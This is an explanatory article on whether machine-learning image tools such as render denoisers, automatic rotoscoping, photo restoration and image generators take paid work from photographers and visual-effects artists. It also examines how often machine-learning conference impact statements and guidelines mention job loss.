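# Does automating image work cost photographers and visual-effects artists their jobs? What researchers say and what the evidence shows

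## What the tools do and whose hours they save

Commercial photographers and visual-effects (VFX) artists make pictures for clients such as advertisers, publishers, shops, film studios and couples getting married. Visual effects are images that artists make or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage, such as a dragon above a real city or a period street without its modern cars. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning software has come into use at nearly every stage of both trades. Some programs clean up computer-generated film frames, and others produce whole pictures from a typed sentence. Some of the researchers who build these programs warn in their papers that artists and photographers could lose work to them. How seriously to take that warning depends first on which cost a given tool cuts and who used to earn that money.

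### What clients pay for

Taking pictures is only part of a photographer's job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers* also lists planning the composition, lighting the subject, improving the images with software, archiving them and finding clients. Photographers who run their own business also book appointments, buy equipment and send bills. Most photographers do their own retouching, which means cropping, correcting colour and removing blemishes. They also talk to clients, sometimes to explain that an idea will not work and to agree on another.

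VFX studios divide the labour more finely. The City of Toronto, where many of these studios operate, describes the main trades in *visual effects roles*. Modelling artists build three-dimensional digital objects. Matchmovers reconstruct the real camera's path so that digital objects move correctly within the filmed shot. Lighting artists place virtual lamps so that an object appears to be in the same room as the actors, and matte painters make the backdrops that a production cannot film or afford.

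Roto artists cut figures out of footage by tracing them, which is called rotoscoping. *Roto artist*, from the British training body ScreenSkills, describes this as repetitive, entry-level work in which the artist traces the figure in every frame if the camera moves. Film usually runs at 24 frames a second, so a five-second shot means 120 outlines of one actor. Compositors then combine footage, models, paintings and cut-out figures into a single image. According to ScreenSkills' *Compositor (VFX)*, they also relight the image where the parts do not match.

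Rendering, the step between the lighting artist's work and the compositor's, is performed by no artist, because a computer calculates the finished image from the digital description of a scene.

### Render denoising

To find the colour of a pixel, a film renderer sends a ray from the virtual camera through that pixel into the scene. Each time the ray hits a surface, the program picks a new direction at random, until the path reaches a lamp or the program stops tracing it. A single path is a poor estimate of the light at that spot, because it may hit the lamp when most directions would miss, so the renderer averages many paths. Neighbouring pixels use different random paths, so their averages differ slightly and the picture looks speckled, like a photograph taken in near darkness.

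If a renderer averages N rays per pixel, and σ is the typical spread between single rays, the variance of the average is σ²/N. The error a viewer notices is the square root of that, σ/√N, so halving the grain takes four times as many rays. If 100 rays give a certain amount of grain, half as much takes 400 and a quarter as much takes 1,600. The textbook *Physically Based Rendering* explains in its chapter *Monte Carlo* that the image improves fast at first, but the last of the noise takes a very long time to go. Glass and polished metal add to the problem because a ray occasionally hits something extremely bright and leaves a lone white pixel, which artists call a firefly.

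Wits University's *The law that sets the price of ray tracing* points out that the same law governs the margin of error in opinion polls. Getting around it with more samples takes a lot of computing. The alternative is to "stop sampling early and repair the image afterwards".

A render denoiser cleans up the grainy image using several maps that the renderer produces with little extra computation. They record how far away each visible surface is, which way it faces, and what colour it has before any light falls on it. These maps contain little grain and already show the pattern of a carpet and the outline of a chair, which leaves the denoiser to estimate the light, for instance where the edge of a shadow runs or how bright a reflection should be. *Machine-learning Denoising in Feature Film Production* (Dahlberg, Adler and Newlin, 2019) explains how the software at Industrial Light & Magic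 (ILM), Disney Animation and Pixar uses the maps. It divides the matt part of the image by the surface colour, cleans what remains, and multiplies the colour back in, so that smoothing the light does not blur the carpet's pattern. It also uses seven neighbouring frames at a time. The three studios trained it on thousands of short sequences, each with a nearly grain-free version and several grainy ones.

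In *Denoising Monte Carlo Renders with Diffusion Models*, Vavilala, Vasanth and Forsyth (2024) give the clearest evidence of how much a denoiser can fill in. They took one stage of DeepFloyd, an openly available text-to-image model, left the text prompt blank, and added a module that feeds in the renderer's maps. For training, they built about 5,650 random scenes and rendered each at 4 rays per pixel for the input and 4,096 for the target. On 4-ray test images, their method scored 39.1 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the target, where higher is better, while three established denoisers scored between 36.3 and 38.8. Much of the quality came from the maps, since DeepFloyd without the added module scored only 27.6. At 64 rays per pixel, the method no longer led, scoring 45.0 against 45.1 for two of the established denoisers.

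The method tended to produce features found in real photographs, such as straight shadow edges and crisp highlights. In one test image, too few rays had landed on a very shiny dragon. The older denoisers blurred its mouth, while the new one filled it with plausible detail that the render did not contain.

Denoising is useful because fully rendering an image takes so long. Vavilala and colleagues put a single fully rendered image at tens to hundreds of processor hours, while their denoiser needed 63 seconds for a high-definition frame on one graphics card. Rendering time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rays, so a frame that takes 40 hours at 4,096 rays would take under 40 minutes at 64, plus about a minute of denoising.

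Studios have cut their ray counts about that steeply. Dylan Sisson of Pixar told befores & afters, in *The story behind RenderMan 25's machine learning Denoiser* (2023), that the company used to average 2,000 to 4,000 samples (traced paths) per pixel. An earlier denoiser brought that down to about 512 on *Finding Dory*, and the machine-learning one to about 64 on *Lightyear*. These are a vendor's figures, since Sisson is a marketing manager and Pixar sells the renderer. Render times fell by less, according to the engineers. Dahlberg and colleagues report that rendering at Disney and Pixar became two to four times faster than with the previous denoisers, and that ILM's slowest renders became two to three times faster than with no denoiser. Production teams used part of the gain to make better-looking images instead of shortening renders.

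The denoiser first saves computing time and electricity on the render farm, the bank of computers that does the rendering, since studios never paid artists to trace light rays by hand. Artists benefit indirectly because they wait less between trials, and Pixar (2024) has since added a version that runs while the artist is still adjusting the scene. ILM's compositors also spent less time removing noise and fireflies by hand, so the software did take over a small amount of paid work.

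A bad denoiser creates work for artists. Vavilala and colleagues note that when it leaves blotches or breaks up fine lines, the artist either renders the scene for longer or paints out the fault in Photoshop or the compositing program Nuke. Dahlberg and colleagues describe a denoiser that returned an opacity of 0.9999 for objects that should have been completely solid, which produced bright pinholes once compositors layered the images. Pixar retrained the software to get rid of them. ILM gave its artists a control for the strength of the denoising so that they could reduce it on close-ups of a character, but someone has to set that control. Hair was a typical problem, and Sisson says the 2023 denoiser copes with it, though a year later Vavilala and colleagues still listed unfamiliar hairstyles among the things that cause denoisers to fail.

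Games use the same technique but have only a fraction of a second to render each frame. Bálint, Salaün and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Superresolution, Sample Adaptively (when Path Tracing)*, render with as little as a quarter of a ray per pixel on average, and a second network selects which pixels get one. Computing power is the limit here too, and without the denoiser players would not get this kind of lighting.

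### Photo restoration, retouching and rotoscoping

Grain is harder to remove from a photograph than from a render, because a camera supplies no clean map of surfaces and colours. Image restoration has to recover a clean picture from the damaged one alone. In *RealRestorer*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nine kinds of damage, including blur, noise, haze, reflections and poor light. The model learns from pairs of pictures, one damaged and one clean. The researchers made some pairs by damaging clean photographs, for instance by averaging the frames of a video to imitate motion blur. For the others, they collected damaged photographs from the web and had strong image models produce the clean versions. Those clean versions are estimates, and a restored face or shop sign may be convincing without being accurate.

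A model no longer has to be trained specifically to restore photographs. General image editors such as Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 can do it too, and Yang and colleagues built their model to narrow the performance gap with these editors.

Most photographers do their own retouching, so restoration mainly saves them evening work or a retoucher's fee. It can also save them a second shoot by making a dark or shaky frame usable. Automatic retouching works in a similar way. The program finds a blemish, dust or a stray passer-by, marks the area, and fills it with what is likely to be there, based on the surrounding pixels and its training.

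Automatic rotoscoping also marks areas, but it leaves the pixels unchanged. The artist clicks on a figure, a segmentation model assigns each pixel to the figure or the background, and the program tracks the outline through the following frames. The artist then checks the result and corrects errors, typically around hair, in fast movement, or where something passes in front of the figure. If the program follows the figure well, a few clicks and a round of corrections replace 120 tracings.

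Studios pay for these hours, and beginners work most of them. The City of Toronto notes that compositors have often worked in other positions first, including rotoscoping. A tool that does the tracing may therefore also remove some of the jobs in which people learn the trade.

### New views of real scenes

Novel view synthesis produces photorealistic images of a real scene from positions where nobody took a photograph. Someone first takes dozens or hundreds of overlapping pictures of, say, a hotel lobby. Software calculates the camera's position for each picture, then fits a model of the lobby to them. In a common method, Gaussian splatting, the model is a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs, often millions of them. The program renders the cloud from one of the original camera positions, compares the result with the photograph taken there, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference.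 After many thousands of adjustments, the program can render the lobby from anywhere near the original positions. Corners that no photograph covers come out blank or smeared, unless a generative model fills them in with made-up detail.

The method mostly saves the modelling artist's time, since rebuilding that lobby by hand can take days or weeks. It may also spare a production a return trip when the director wants a different angle, which can mean fewer visits for a photographer. But it still needs good photographs, so photographers can also sell it as a new service.

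### Image and video generation

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) surveys a decade of methods, including diffusion, which became the basis of many text-to-image systems. In training, developers add random noise to pictures step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise instead of a scene or photograph and removes the noise in stages, using the user's text to steer each stage towards an image that would fit such a caption. The models learn which images fit which captions from enormous collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the internet.

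Video generation extends this to many frames, which must be consistent with one another. Shirvani lists the main bottlenecks as keeping longer clips coherent, controlling motion, and needing much more computing power.

Image generation is closely related to render denoising. DeepFloyd has been used for both, which shows that the same family of model can clean up a render or make a picture from a written request. The two tasks differ in how much of the picture people have already made. A denoiser uses the renderer's maps of a scene that modellers, animators and lighting artists have built in detail, so it only has to estimate the remaining light. A twenty-word request leaves nearly everything to the program, including the pose, lens, furniture and weather. Generation can therefore save more money. An advertiser who gets a finished picture without a shoot doesn't pay for a studio, a model,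 lighting or a photographer.

### Machine time, artists' hours and lost commissions

Counting losses requires distinguishing tasks, jobs and commissions. A task is one piece of work, such as tracing a figure or lighting a chair. A job is a person's place in an occupation, whether as an employee or self-employed, and includes many tasks. A commission is a client's paid order for a particular result, such as forty photographs of chairs for a catalogue. Economists call it displacement when someone loses paid work because a machine now does a task they were paid to do.

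Render denoising is the clearest case of a tool that saves machine time, which lowers computing costs. It displaces few workers because hardly anyone earned a living from the task. Automatic rotoscoping saves artists' hours, since clients still commission an artist, who finishes the work sooner. Whether that artist then earns less, takes on more work or loses a colleague depends on prices and on how many more pictures clients order when pictures get cheaper. Image generation can let clients do without the artist altogether.

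Whether a tool saves a photographer time or replaces the photographer depends as much on how it is used as on which tool it is. A photographer who uses an image generator to extend the backdrop of a portrait saves an hour of retouching. A furniture shop that uses the same program to make its catalogue no longer hires a photographer for the job, and a shopkeeper who cleans up phone snapshots with a restoration tool may not either. Denoisers seldom let customers bypass professionals in this way, because they are useful only to someone with a finished three-dimensional scene.

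Losses of this last kind are also the hardest to see in official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 145,000 photographers' jobs in the United States in 2025, 67 percent of them held by self-employed people. The Bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators* lists 51,900 jobs, 63 percent of them held by self-employed people. Self-employed photographers lose work when clients hire them less often or stop hiring them, and a photographer with half as many commissions as the year before is still counted as having one job.

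## How often machine-learning papers mention lost work

Researchers who warn that their method could leave artists with less work usually do so in an impact statement, a passage on the research's possible effects on society. In 2020 a large machine-learning conference made these statements compulsory. The rule lasted one year and produced nearly 1,900 statements from every branch of the field. Two research teams have since studied which harms the statements mention.

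### How the statements became compulsory

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Other researchers review each paper, and the organisers, called program chairs, decide what a paper must contain. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues proposed that reviewers expect papers to discuss the harm computing research could do as well as the good.

Two years later NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, introduced such a rule. Every paper submitted in 2020 had to include a section on its "possible societal consequences – both positive and negative". The section did not count towards the page limit. The template suggested covering who might benefit, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method relied on biases in its data. Authors who thought the rule did not apply to them, for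 instance because their work was purely theoretical, could say so. Reviewers could refer a paper that worried them to a panel of ethics experts.

After surveying authors, the 2021 chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed societal impacts. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (NeurIPS, 2021) describes the list of questions that replaced the separate section, including "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted toward the page limit. The chairs allowed an extra page to make room, though authors could also use it for more results.

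### What researchers wrote in 2020

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, drew 300 statements at random from the 1,899 papers of the 2020 conference and grouped the consequences mentioned in them by theme. Employment or work came up in 19 statements (6.3 percent), compared with 72 (24 percent) for bias and 58 (19.3 percent) for privacy. Two of the papers that the researchers cite under the work theme are about images, and one of those is about denoising.

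At most 6.3 percent of the sampled papers warn about lost jobs, because that figure covers any mention of effects on employment or work, including the hope that a method will spare people dull tasks. The sample was 300 randomly chosen papers, so the share mentioning such effects across the whole conference is probably between 4 and 10 percent, or roughly 80 to 180 papers.

The sample also covers all of machine learning, and few of the papers were about images. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected 1,898 statements from the whole conference. Only 96 of the papers had computer vision, the study of images and video, as their main subject, so a random 300 would contain about 15 of them. Some other image papers were filed under broader headings such as deep learning, but the sample is still far too small to show how often image researchers mention jobs. Their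 rate could be several times higher than 6.3 percent without changing the overall figure much.

Ashurst and colleagues counted words instead of themes. They listed the 30 most frequent words that they judged to be about effects on society. "Privacy" appears 403 times, "biases" 334 times and "fairness" 243 times, and "safety" is last with 202. The list has no word for jobs, employment or labour. The measure is crude because authors who discuss lost work may write "jobs", "employment" or "workers", and each word needed more than 200 uses on its own to make the list. "Bias" also has a technical meaning in statistics unrelated to unfair treatment. Still, privacy and fairness came up much more often than work in both the word counts and the themes.

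All these papers date from before text-to-image programs reached the general public, and researchers writing today may well be more alert to the effect on artists. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for papers from 2025 or 2026. The checklist has made that harder, as Ashurst and colleagues predicted, because the discussion of social impact can now be anywhere in a paper. For example, *LinPrim* (von Lützow and Nießner, 2025), a paper on novel view synthesis, includes the full NeurIPS checklist with answers. It answers yes to the question about discussing the work's impact on society and gives a section number. Anyone repeating the count would have to read that section to find out whether it mentions jobs, and do the same for thousands of other papers.

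### What the conferences ask for in 2026

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate section on impact. Authors answer each question yes, no or not applicable, and can add a sentence or two of explanation. A "no" with a good reason is acceptable.

The NeurIPS checklist guidelines do not include lost work among their examples of harm, which are disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, decisions that treat some groups unfairly, and threats to privacy and security. In 2022 the examples also included the environmental impact of training huge models, but NeurIPS has since removed it. The conference's Code of Ethics names eight areas of particular concern, and livelihoods are not one of them. It covers fair pay for people who take part in research, and it mentions the right to work once, in a passage on obeying local laws.

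In its 2026 call for papers, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, does require a separate statement on ethical aspects and future consequences for society, which does not count towards the page limit. Authors can still copy a ready-made text saying that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends this text for papers whose effects are already well established for machine learning in general. It encourages authors to consider whether they have more to report, and notes that the stock text will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper on ethical grounds. Job loss from automation is arguably one of the best-known effects of machine learning, so an author could reasonably use the stock text instead of discussing it.

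ICML's *Research Ethics* lists the categories under which reviewers can flag a paper, including discrimination, human rights, privacy and legal compliance. It also says that authors who train on copyrighted material should address that in their impact statement. The list therefore covers copyright, but not the commissions an illustrator might lose to a model trained on her pictures.

In its 2026 guidelines, CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, invites authors to consider possible harms and expects a written discussion when those harms are significant. Its list includes a detrimental effect on "people's livelihood or economic security", but the examples under that heading concern dignity and privacy at work, surveillance of workers, and health and safety. They describe worse conditions for people who keep their jobs. ECCV, the European counterpart, uses the same list and traces its guidelines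 through earlier CVPR versions to a 2021 NeurIPS text.

CVPR used to press authors a little harder to discuss possible harms. In the *Ethics Guidelines* for 2022, the organisers "strongly encouraged" them to do so in every submission, but did not require it, and asked reviewers to count a serious attempt in the paper's favour.

Some versions of the list do include automation. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) ask whether a paper could threaten people's economic security "via automation or disrupting an industry", and the ethics guidelines of the journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) use the same words. The examples in the checklist that NeurIPS authors fill in do not include this harm.

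### Whether the examples steer authors

Researchers who have built a better image generator might leave out lost work if they read the NeurIPS checklist shortly before the deadline. NeurIPS suggests writing that people could use the method to make deepfakes for disinformation, and one paragraph on that is enough to answer "yes". Reviewers shouldn't mark the paper down for adding a paragraph on illustrators, since NeurIPS tells them to reward authors who are open about possible harm, but the page limit means that paragraph would take space from the results.

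There is some evidence that the template influenced what authors wrote in the 2020 statements. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors kept closely to its four points, among which bias was the only specific harm. Bias also had the largest share of the six themes that Ashurst and colleagues cite from Nanayakkara and colleagues, ahead of robustness at 21 percent, privacy at 19, the environment and interpretability at 10 each, and labour at 6. But bias was already much discussed in 2020, and many authors would have raised it unprompted.

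Other evidence suggests that the examples aren't the main reason so few authors mention lost work. The template also asked who might be put at a disadvantage, so authors could have mentioned workers whose tasks a machine could take over, but only about one in sixteen wrote anything about work. The checklist's examples can't explain that low count, because NeurIPS published them a year later. The organisers probably drew on the same worries as the authors. If so, the list mostly reflects what the field already had in mind, though leaving jobs off it makes them a little easier to keep overlooking. A proper test would compare similar image papers from venues whose guidance mentions automation, such as TMLR, and venues whose guidance doesn't, such as NeurIPS. No such comparison seems to exist.

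Lost work also differs from most of the harms on the list in its cause. Disinformation and fake profiles are misuse, and unfair decisions often result from a system that works badly. A photographer loses a catalogue commission because the image generator works well and the shop uses it as its makers intended. NeurIPS asks authors to consider harm from technology that is "being used as intended and functioning correctly", but doesn't give an example of work lost in this way.

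### The dispute over their usefulness

Critics say most of the statements are thin. The average in the collection of Ashurst and colleagues is 169 words, about seven sentences, and half have 138 words or fewer. The shortest read only "Not applicable". The rule also allowed long statements, and the longest, at 4,337 words, is in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In 185 papers, or 10 percent, the researchers effectively declined to write a statement. This happened in only 2 percent of papers on applications, compared with 25 percent of theory papers. Computer-vision statements averaged 166 words, while those on language processing averaged 223 even without the GPT-3 paper.

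In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. That is hardly long enough to find out how many photographers there are or what their clients pay for. A warning about jobs written this quickly is an informed guess by someone who knows the software better than the trade. None of the three conferences asks authors to check later whether a harm they predicted happened.

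The statements also tend to be favourable. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" against 0.6 of "limitation". They call the method a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in medicine, without any of these words. They suggest that some authors may have confused the requirement with funding applications, which often ask about the benefits of the work. They also note that 38 percent of the papers had at least one author working in industry, and that researchers may prefer to discuss risks that are small or do not threaten their employer.

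Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, examined the NeurIPS rule as a way of governing research. They warned that, among other dangers, a compulsory statement could trivialise ethics and give a false sense of security. ICML's ready-made text makes this worry more concrete, because a conference can now report that every paper has an impact statement even if many contain the same two sentences.

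The main defence of researchers who write little about lost work is that inventors of basic methods cannot foresee how others will use them. All three conferences accept this to some degree. NeurIPS does not expect someone who improves a general algorithm for optimising neural networks to mention that the algorithm could also speed up the making of deepfakes. ICML says that unforeseeable or speculative uses of general-purpose methods may lie outside a paper's scope. CVPR adds that effects on the world often come from many papers together, so they are hard to attribute to any one paper.

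Von Lützow and Nießner rebuild photographed scenes from see-through octahedra and tetrahedra instead of the coloured blobs of Gaussian splatting, and get similar quality with fewer pieces. It would be hard to work out from their paper how many modelling artists a studio will employ in five years, although this line of research may well affect that number. That difficulty is a much weaker defence for not mentioning lost work in the case of a program that automates rotoscoping. Its developers know who does the tracing now, because the program is meant to replace that labour.

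Nine in ten papers at the 2020 conference made some attempt at a statement, as did three quarters of the theory papers, which were explicitly allowed to skip it. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the rule said that the thought process was the most valuable part, and 16 percent of respondents had sought outside help. Ashurst and colleagues add that reading many statements together shows which harms researchers widely recognise and which they neglect. They consider a single year with little guidance too short a trial to judge what such a rule could achieve.

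## What image researchers say about artists' jobs

Image researchers who mention artists' jobs usually do so in a sentence or two at the end of a paper or in an appendix. Individual statements show what those researchers expect but not how common the worry is, and the 6.3 percent counted at NeurIPS in 2020 covers all of machine learning. Some researchers expect software to take over artists' tasks, while others expect it to bring in new competitors or free artists for better work. A warning carries more weight if the researchers cite evidence and say who would lose out, and if the worry led them to build the tool differently.

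### Visual effects

Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues raised the issue in *Mip-NeRF 360* (2021), before text-to-image programs reached the general public. They write that people could use their novel view synthesis method to make visual effects, "a task that is currently labor intensive", and that it "may negatively affect job opportunities for artists".

Barron and colleagues warn about artists' jobs in half a sentence, after passages on deepfakes and surveillance and just before one on the energy that training uses. They call the harms of reconstructing real scenes, which include surveillance and lost work, "modest". They cite no source for the claim about jobs and do not say which artists they mean.

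The method gives a better idea of who those artists might be. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that stores a single scene. Given a point in the scene and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, meaning how solid the scene is at that point. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera, divides it into intervals and adds up the colours it finds:

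C = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour of interval i. Its weight wᵢ is the share of the ray that reaches the interval, multiplied by the fraction of that share the interval blocks. If a patch of mist blocks 20 percent of the ray and the wall behind it blocks 90 percent of the rest, the mist has a weight of 0.2 and the wall 0.72. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs.

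Earlier NeRFs rendered single objects well but backgrounds badly, because a street or a landscape extends a long way and a network can store only so much detail. Barron and colleagues leave points within distance 1 of the centre in place and move a point at any greater distance r to distance 2 − 1/r. A tree at distance 10 moves to 1.9 and a hill at distance 100 moves to 1.99, so the whole landscape fits into a ball of radius 2, in which faraway things take up little room. Most film shots have this kind of background, so the change makes the method more useful to a studio.

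To test the method, the researchers photographed nine scenes between 100 and 330 times each, spending at most 20 minutes per scene. The average squared error was 57 percent lower than with the method's predecessor. Training took about seven hours on specialised hardware, which is short compared with modelling a place by hand, so the warning is plausible for modelling artists. Matte painters are safer when they paint places that do not exist, since the method needs photographs of a real place.

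The tests give much less support to the idea that the method could make visual effects. Nothing moved in any of the nine scenes. The researchers kept the camera settings fixed and photographed the outdoor scenes under an overcast sky so that their own shadows would be faint. The finished models missed thin details such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel, and the researchers expected quality to drop if the virtual camera moved far from the centre. A NeRF of this kind also stores the lighting from the day of the shoot as part of the scene, so a dragon added to the street would cast no shadow on it until an artist made one. The experiments cover part of one step in effects work, so the warning about jobs goes well beyond what they tested.

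The paper appeared at the 2022 CVPR conference, whose organisers strongly encouraged authors to discuss possible harms, which may be one reason it includes the passage. Barron and colleagues do not mention changing the method in response.

### Competition from beginners

Ruta, Canet Tarrés and colleagues (2023) write in *DIFF-NST* that software like theirs makes it easier for novices to enter the field, so artists who are now at novice level "may find more competition in this space, reducing work opportunities". In their view, skilled artists gain tools that let them take their work further.

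DIFF-NST does style transfer, which means redrawing a photograph in the manner of a given artwork. Older methods mostly changed colours and textures, so a portrait in the style of a cubist painting would keep a face with ordinary proportions. DIFF-NST also changes the shapes. It runs the photograph backwards through Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, in 50 steps and saves the noise that the generator predicts at each step. It then generates a new picture, putting the saved noise back in from step 5 to step 45 to preserve the composition, while small added networks feed in information from the artwork. Starting this at a later step makes the shapes follow the artwork more closely and the photograph less.

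The user does not need to draw or describe the style in words, so the point about novices is plausible. Ruta and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the results of five methods on 750 pictures. DIFF-NST got 30.5 percent of the votes for the closest match to the artwork's style, and the runner-up got 26.0 percent. For keeping the structure of the photograph, DIFF-NST got 17.4 percent and the leader got 32.2 percent. The researchers count the low score as a success because they wanted the shapes to change. The crowd workers were not buying illustrations, so their votes don't show whether a client would accept such a picture instead of commissioning one.

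Experienced illustrators would face new competition if the software let beginners produce work that clients would accept in place of theirs. If clients still see a difference, the competition would stay among the cheaper commissions, where many illustrators build their first portfolio. Ruta and colleagues expect some established digital artists to lose opportunities as well. They compare this with the arrival of digital art, which they say hurt some artists who worked in physical media. They cite no source for the comparison or for their claim about novices.

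Three of the six authors worked at Adobe, which sells software to artists and gains customers when more people start making images, so the company had no obvious interest in publishing their warning. The controls in DIFF-NST let users influence the result, but the researchers present them as a technical strength and do not connect them with artists' work.

### Photographers and image generators

Since 2023, some developers of image generators have written that the technology could disrupt job markets in photography, digital art, design and entertainment. They have also written that artists and designers who rely on traditional methods could lose their jobs and need retraining.

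Artists who take up the software may be safe, as the phrase "traditional methods" suggests, as long as clients still commission artists. But a shop that generates its own catalogue images has no more reason to hire a photographer who uses the software than one who doesn't.

Most of these statements cite no evidence about work, although one team had results that bear on it. In a 2023 experiment, 50 people looked at real and generated photographs and misjudged 38.7 percent of them, even though they were looking for fakes and took about 18 seconds over each picture. Generated people were easier to spot than generated objects. If buyers react in the same way, product photographers are at more risk than portrait photographers. But buyers who cannot spot a fake may still be unwilling to buy one. A shop also needs a picture that shows its own chair accurately, including the legs and fabric, and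 the participants did not have to check for that.

The team expected cheap pictures to squeeze the market for artists and photographers, and oddly listed this among the technology's positive effects. It then reassured readers that generated pictures have no soul and that people will go on valuing human artists. The experiment itself makes this hard to rely on for catalogue work, because a buyer who cannot tell a generated chair from a photographed one has little reason to pay extra for the photographer's imagination. The reassurance is more convincing for pictures whose value depends on who made them or on what happened in front of the camera, such as wedding photographs, which couples want as a record of the day.

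Developers also tend to list savings and lost jobs as if they were separate, though part of what a publisher saves is the fee an illustrator no longer gets. In 2024, one team reported that its software for making repeated pictures of the same character needs about five minutes to learn the character and then 8 to 11 seconds per picture, or roughly 20 minutes for a hundred pictures. The team describes this as saving time and money for animation, advertising and publishing, and mentions lost jobs in the next paragraph.

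The remedies in these statements mostly address harms other than job loss. Developers propose watermarks and labels to prevent deception, filters to block explicit pictures, and more varied training data to reduce bias. For lost work, they suggest retraining artists, but they do not say who would pay for it or what artists should train for. Labels might also help photographers if customers prefer real photographs.

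Some teams did involve artists. One had three professional artists among the ten people who compared its pictures with those of a rival model. Another, whose method builds a picture from separately described regions, surveyed artists and designers. It also had an artist try out the idea with her own labelled sketches, and she was mostly positive. Both teams asked about the pictures, such as how well they matched the description or how good they looked. Neither reports asking the artists whether they expected to earn less. The second team acknowledges that traditional artists fear losing business to amateurs, and that a generator can learn from a few examples a style that took years to develop. It compares the technology's effect with that of photography on realistic painting, and concludes that artists should welcome the technology as a tool.

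### Better work for designers

Lundin, Sollami and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful in *Copyspace*. At the business-software company Salesforce, they worked on a program that finds the best place for text on a picture. A designer making an email banner chooses and edits pictures, builds up layers, then places and formats the text. Experts marked suitable text areas on 20,000 free pictures for the project. The researchers trained object-detection models, which normally draw boxes around things such as cars or people, to draw boxes around those areas.

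They acknowledge that their work could automate a step in a designer's job. They compare designers to physicians, who they say should "practice at the top of their license", leaving routine tasks to others. A designer who no longer has to place text could concentrate on wording and fonts. They add that there are many cases, such as cash machines, "where automation provided increased efficiency and jobs". They give no source for this, and whether the comparison holds is a question for economists.

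The comparison with physicians also has a weakness. Doctors who hand over routine tasks still have many difficult ones that the law reserves for them, whereas no law reserves the choice of a font for designers. In many agencies a copywriter writes the words, so a designer who moved on to wording would be taking over a colleague's task. Language models can now write advertising copy too, so that work is less secure than it was in 2020.

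The program could take over only part of the work of placing text on pictures. On a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with the experts' boxes, one of the models scored 76.2 on the simplest pictures and 34.3, 17.3 and 9 on three increasingly complicated groups. These scores somewhat understate the model's performance, because the experts had not marked every good place for text. Even so, a designer in 2020 would have had to place the text on most complicated pictures. The simplest group made up 88 percent of the pictures in this comparison, so if companies choose similar pictures for their banners, the program could handle a large share of the placing.

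Placing text on a single banner is a small job, but the same software can also make many versions of an advertisement from one picture. Salesforce promoted Einstein Designer as a way to personalise designs in large numbers. A company that sends every customer a different banner gets far more banners than it would have paid designers to make, so nobody loses a commission for the extra ones. The designer who used to make the one banner for everybody might lose that job, or might now design the template the program uses to make the others. Lundin and colleagues do not say which they expect.

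Whether designers keep the work also depends on where the program runs. In a designer's own software, it would suggest a position for the text that the designer could accept or move, but in a system that sends out finished emails, it would leave the designer nothing to do on each banner. Lundin and colleagues describe text placement as one component of a system that generates whole designs, and they do not propose limits on how companies use it.

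### Photo restoration

Researchers who restore photographs worry for different reasons. In *Elucidating and Endowing the Diffusion Training Paradigm for General Image Restoration*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked on networks that remove haze, rain and snow from pictures or brighten dark ones. Such networks often do well on the kinds of damage they were trained on and badly on anything else. One established network scored 29.3 decibels on haze like that in its training pictures and 17.3 on haze from another collection, which means its squared error was about sixteen times as large.

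Lu and colleagues first train a network to generate clean pictures, so that it learns what pictures normally look like. They then train it on pairs of damaged and clean pictures, while limiting changes to the parts of the network that matter most for what it learned first. This narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar damage but didn't close it. Their network scored 29.1 decibels on familiar haze and 20.7 on unfamiliar haze. Its score fell from 37.5 on familiar rain to 16.9 on unfamiliar rain, while the established networks fell to between 13 and 14.

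Drops of this size leave work for people. When a picture does not resemble the training data, the photographer has to check the result and often correct it, so the software saves some retouching time but does not replace the retoucher. A customer working without a professional may not notice the errors.

Lu and colleagues also describe a trade-off. Networks trained to reproduce the original picture usually stay closer to it, while networks that generate a picture usually produce a more pleasing one. The details that generative networks invent matter most when someone relies on the picture as a record, such as a doctor reading a scan or a court looking at a blurred number plate. In such cases, the software's mistakes can harm the patient or the defendant.

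Automating restoration also harms fewer workers in obvious ways, because photographers mostly retouch their own pictures. Much of the research on removing haze, rain and snow is useful for cameras on cars and buildings, whose pictures retouchers never worked on. People who repair damaged family photographs for a fee probably have the most to lose, since their customers can now use a program instead. For these reasons, restoration papers may well mention jobs less often than papers on image generation, but only a count could confirm this.

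The difference between image restoration and image generation is shrinking because general image editors can do both. A shopkeeper who uses one to clean up a snapshot of a chair can just as easily ask it for a picture of the chair in a sunlit room.

### Claims that evidence can test

Nearly all these statements use "may" or "could". A claim that a method may reduce job opportunities remains true even if nobody loses a job. A testable claim would specify which workers would lose what, and compared with whom. For example, researchers could test the warning about visual effects by checking whether studios that reconstruct places from photographs hire fewer modelling artists per film than studios that build them by hand.

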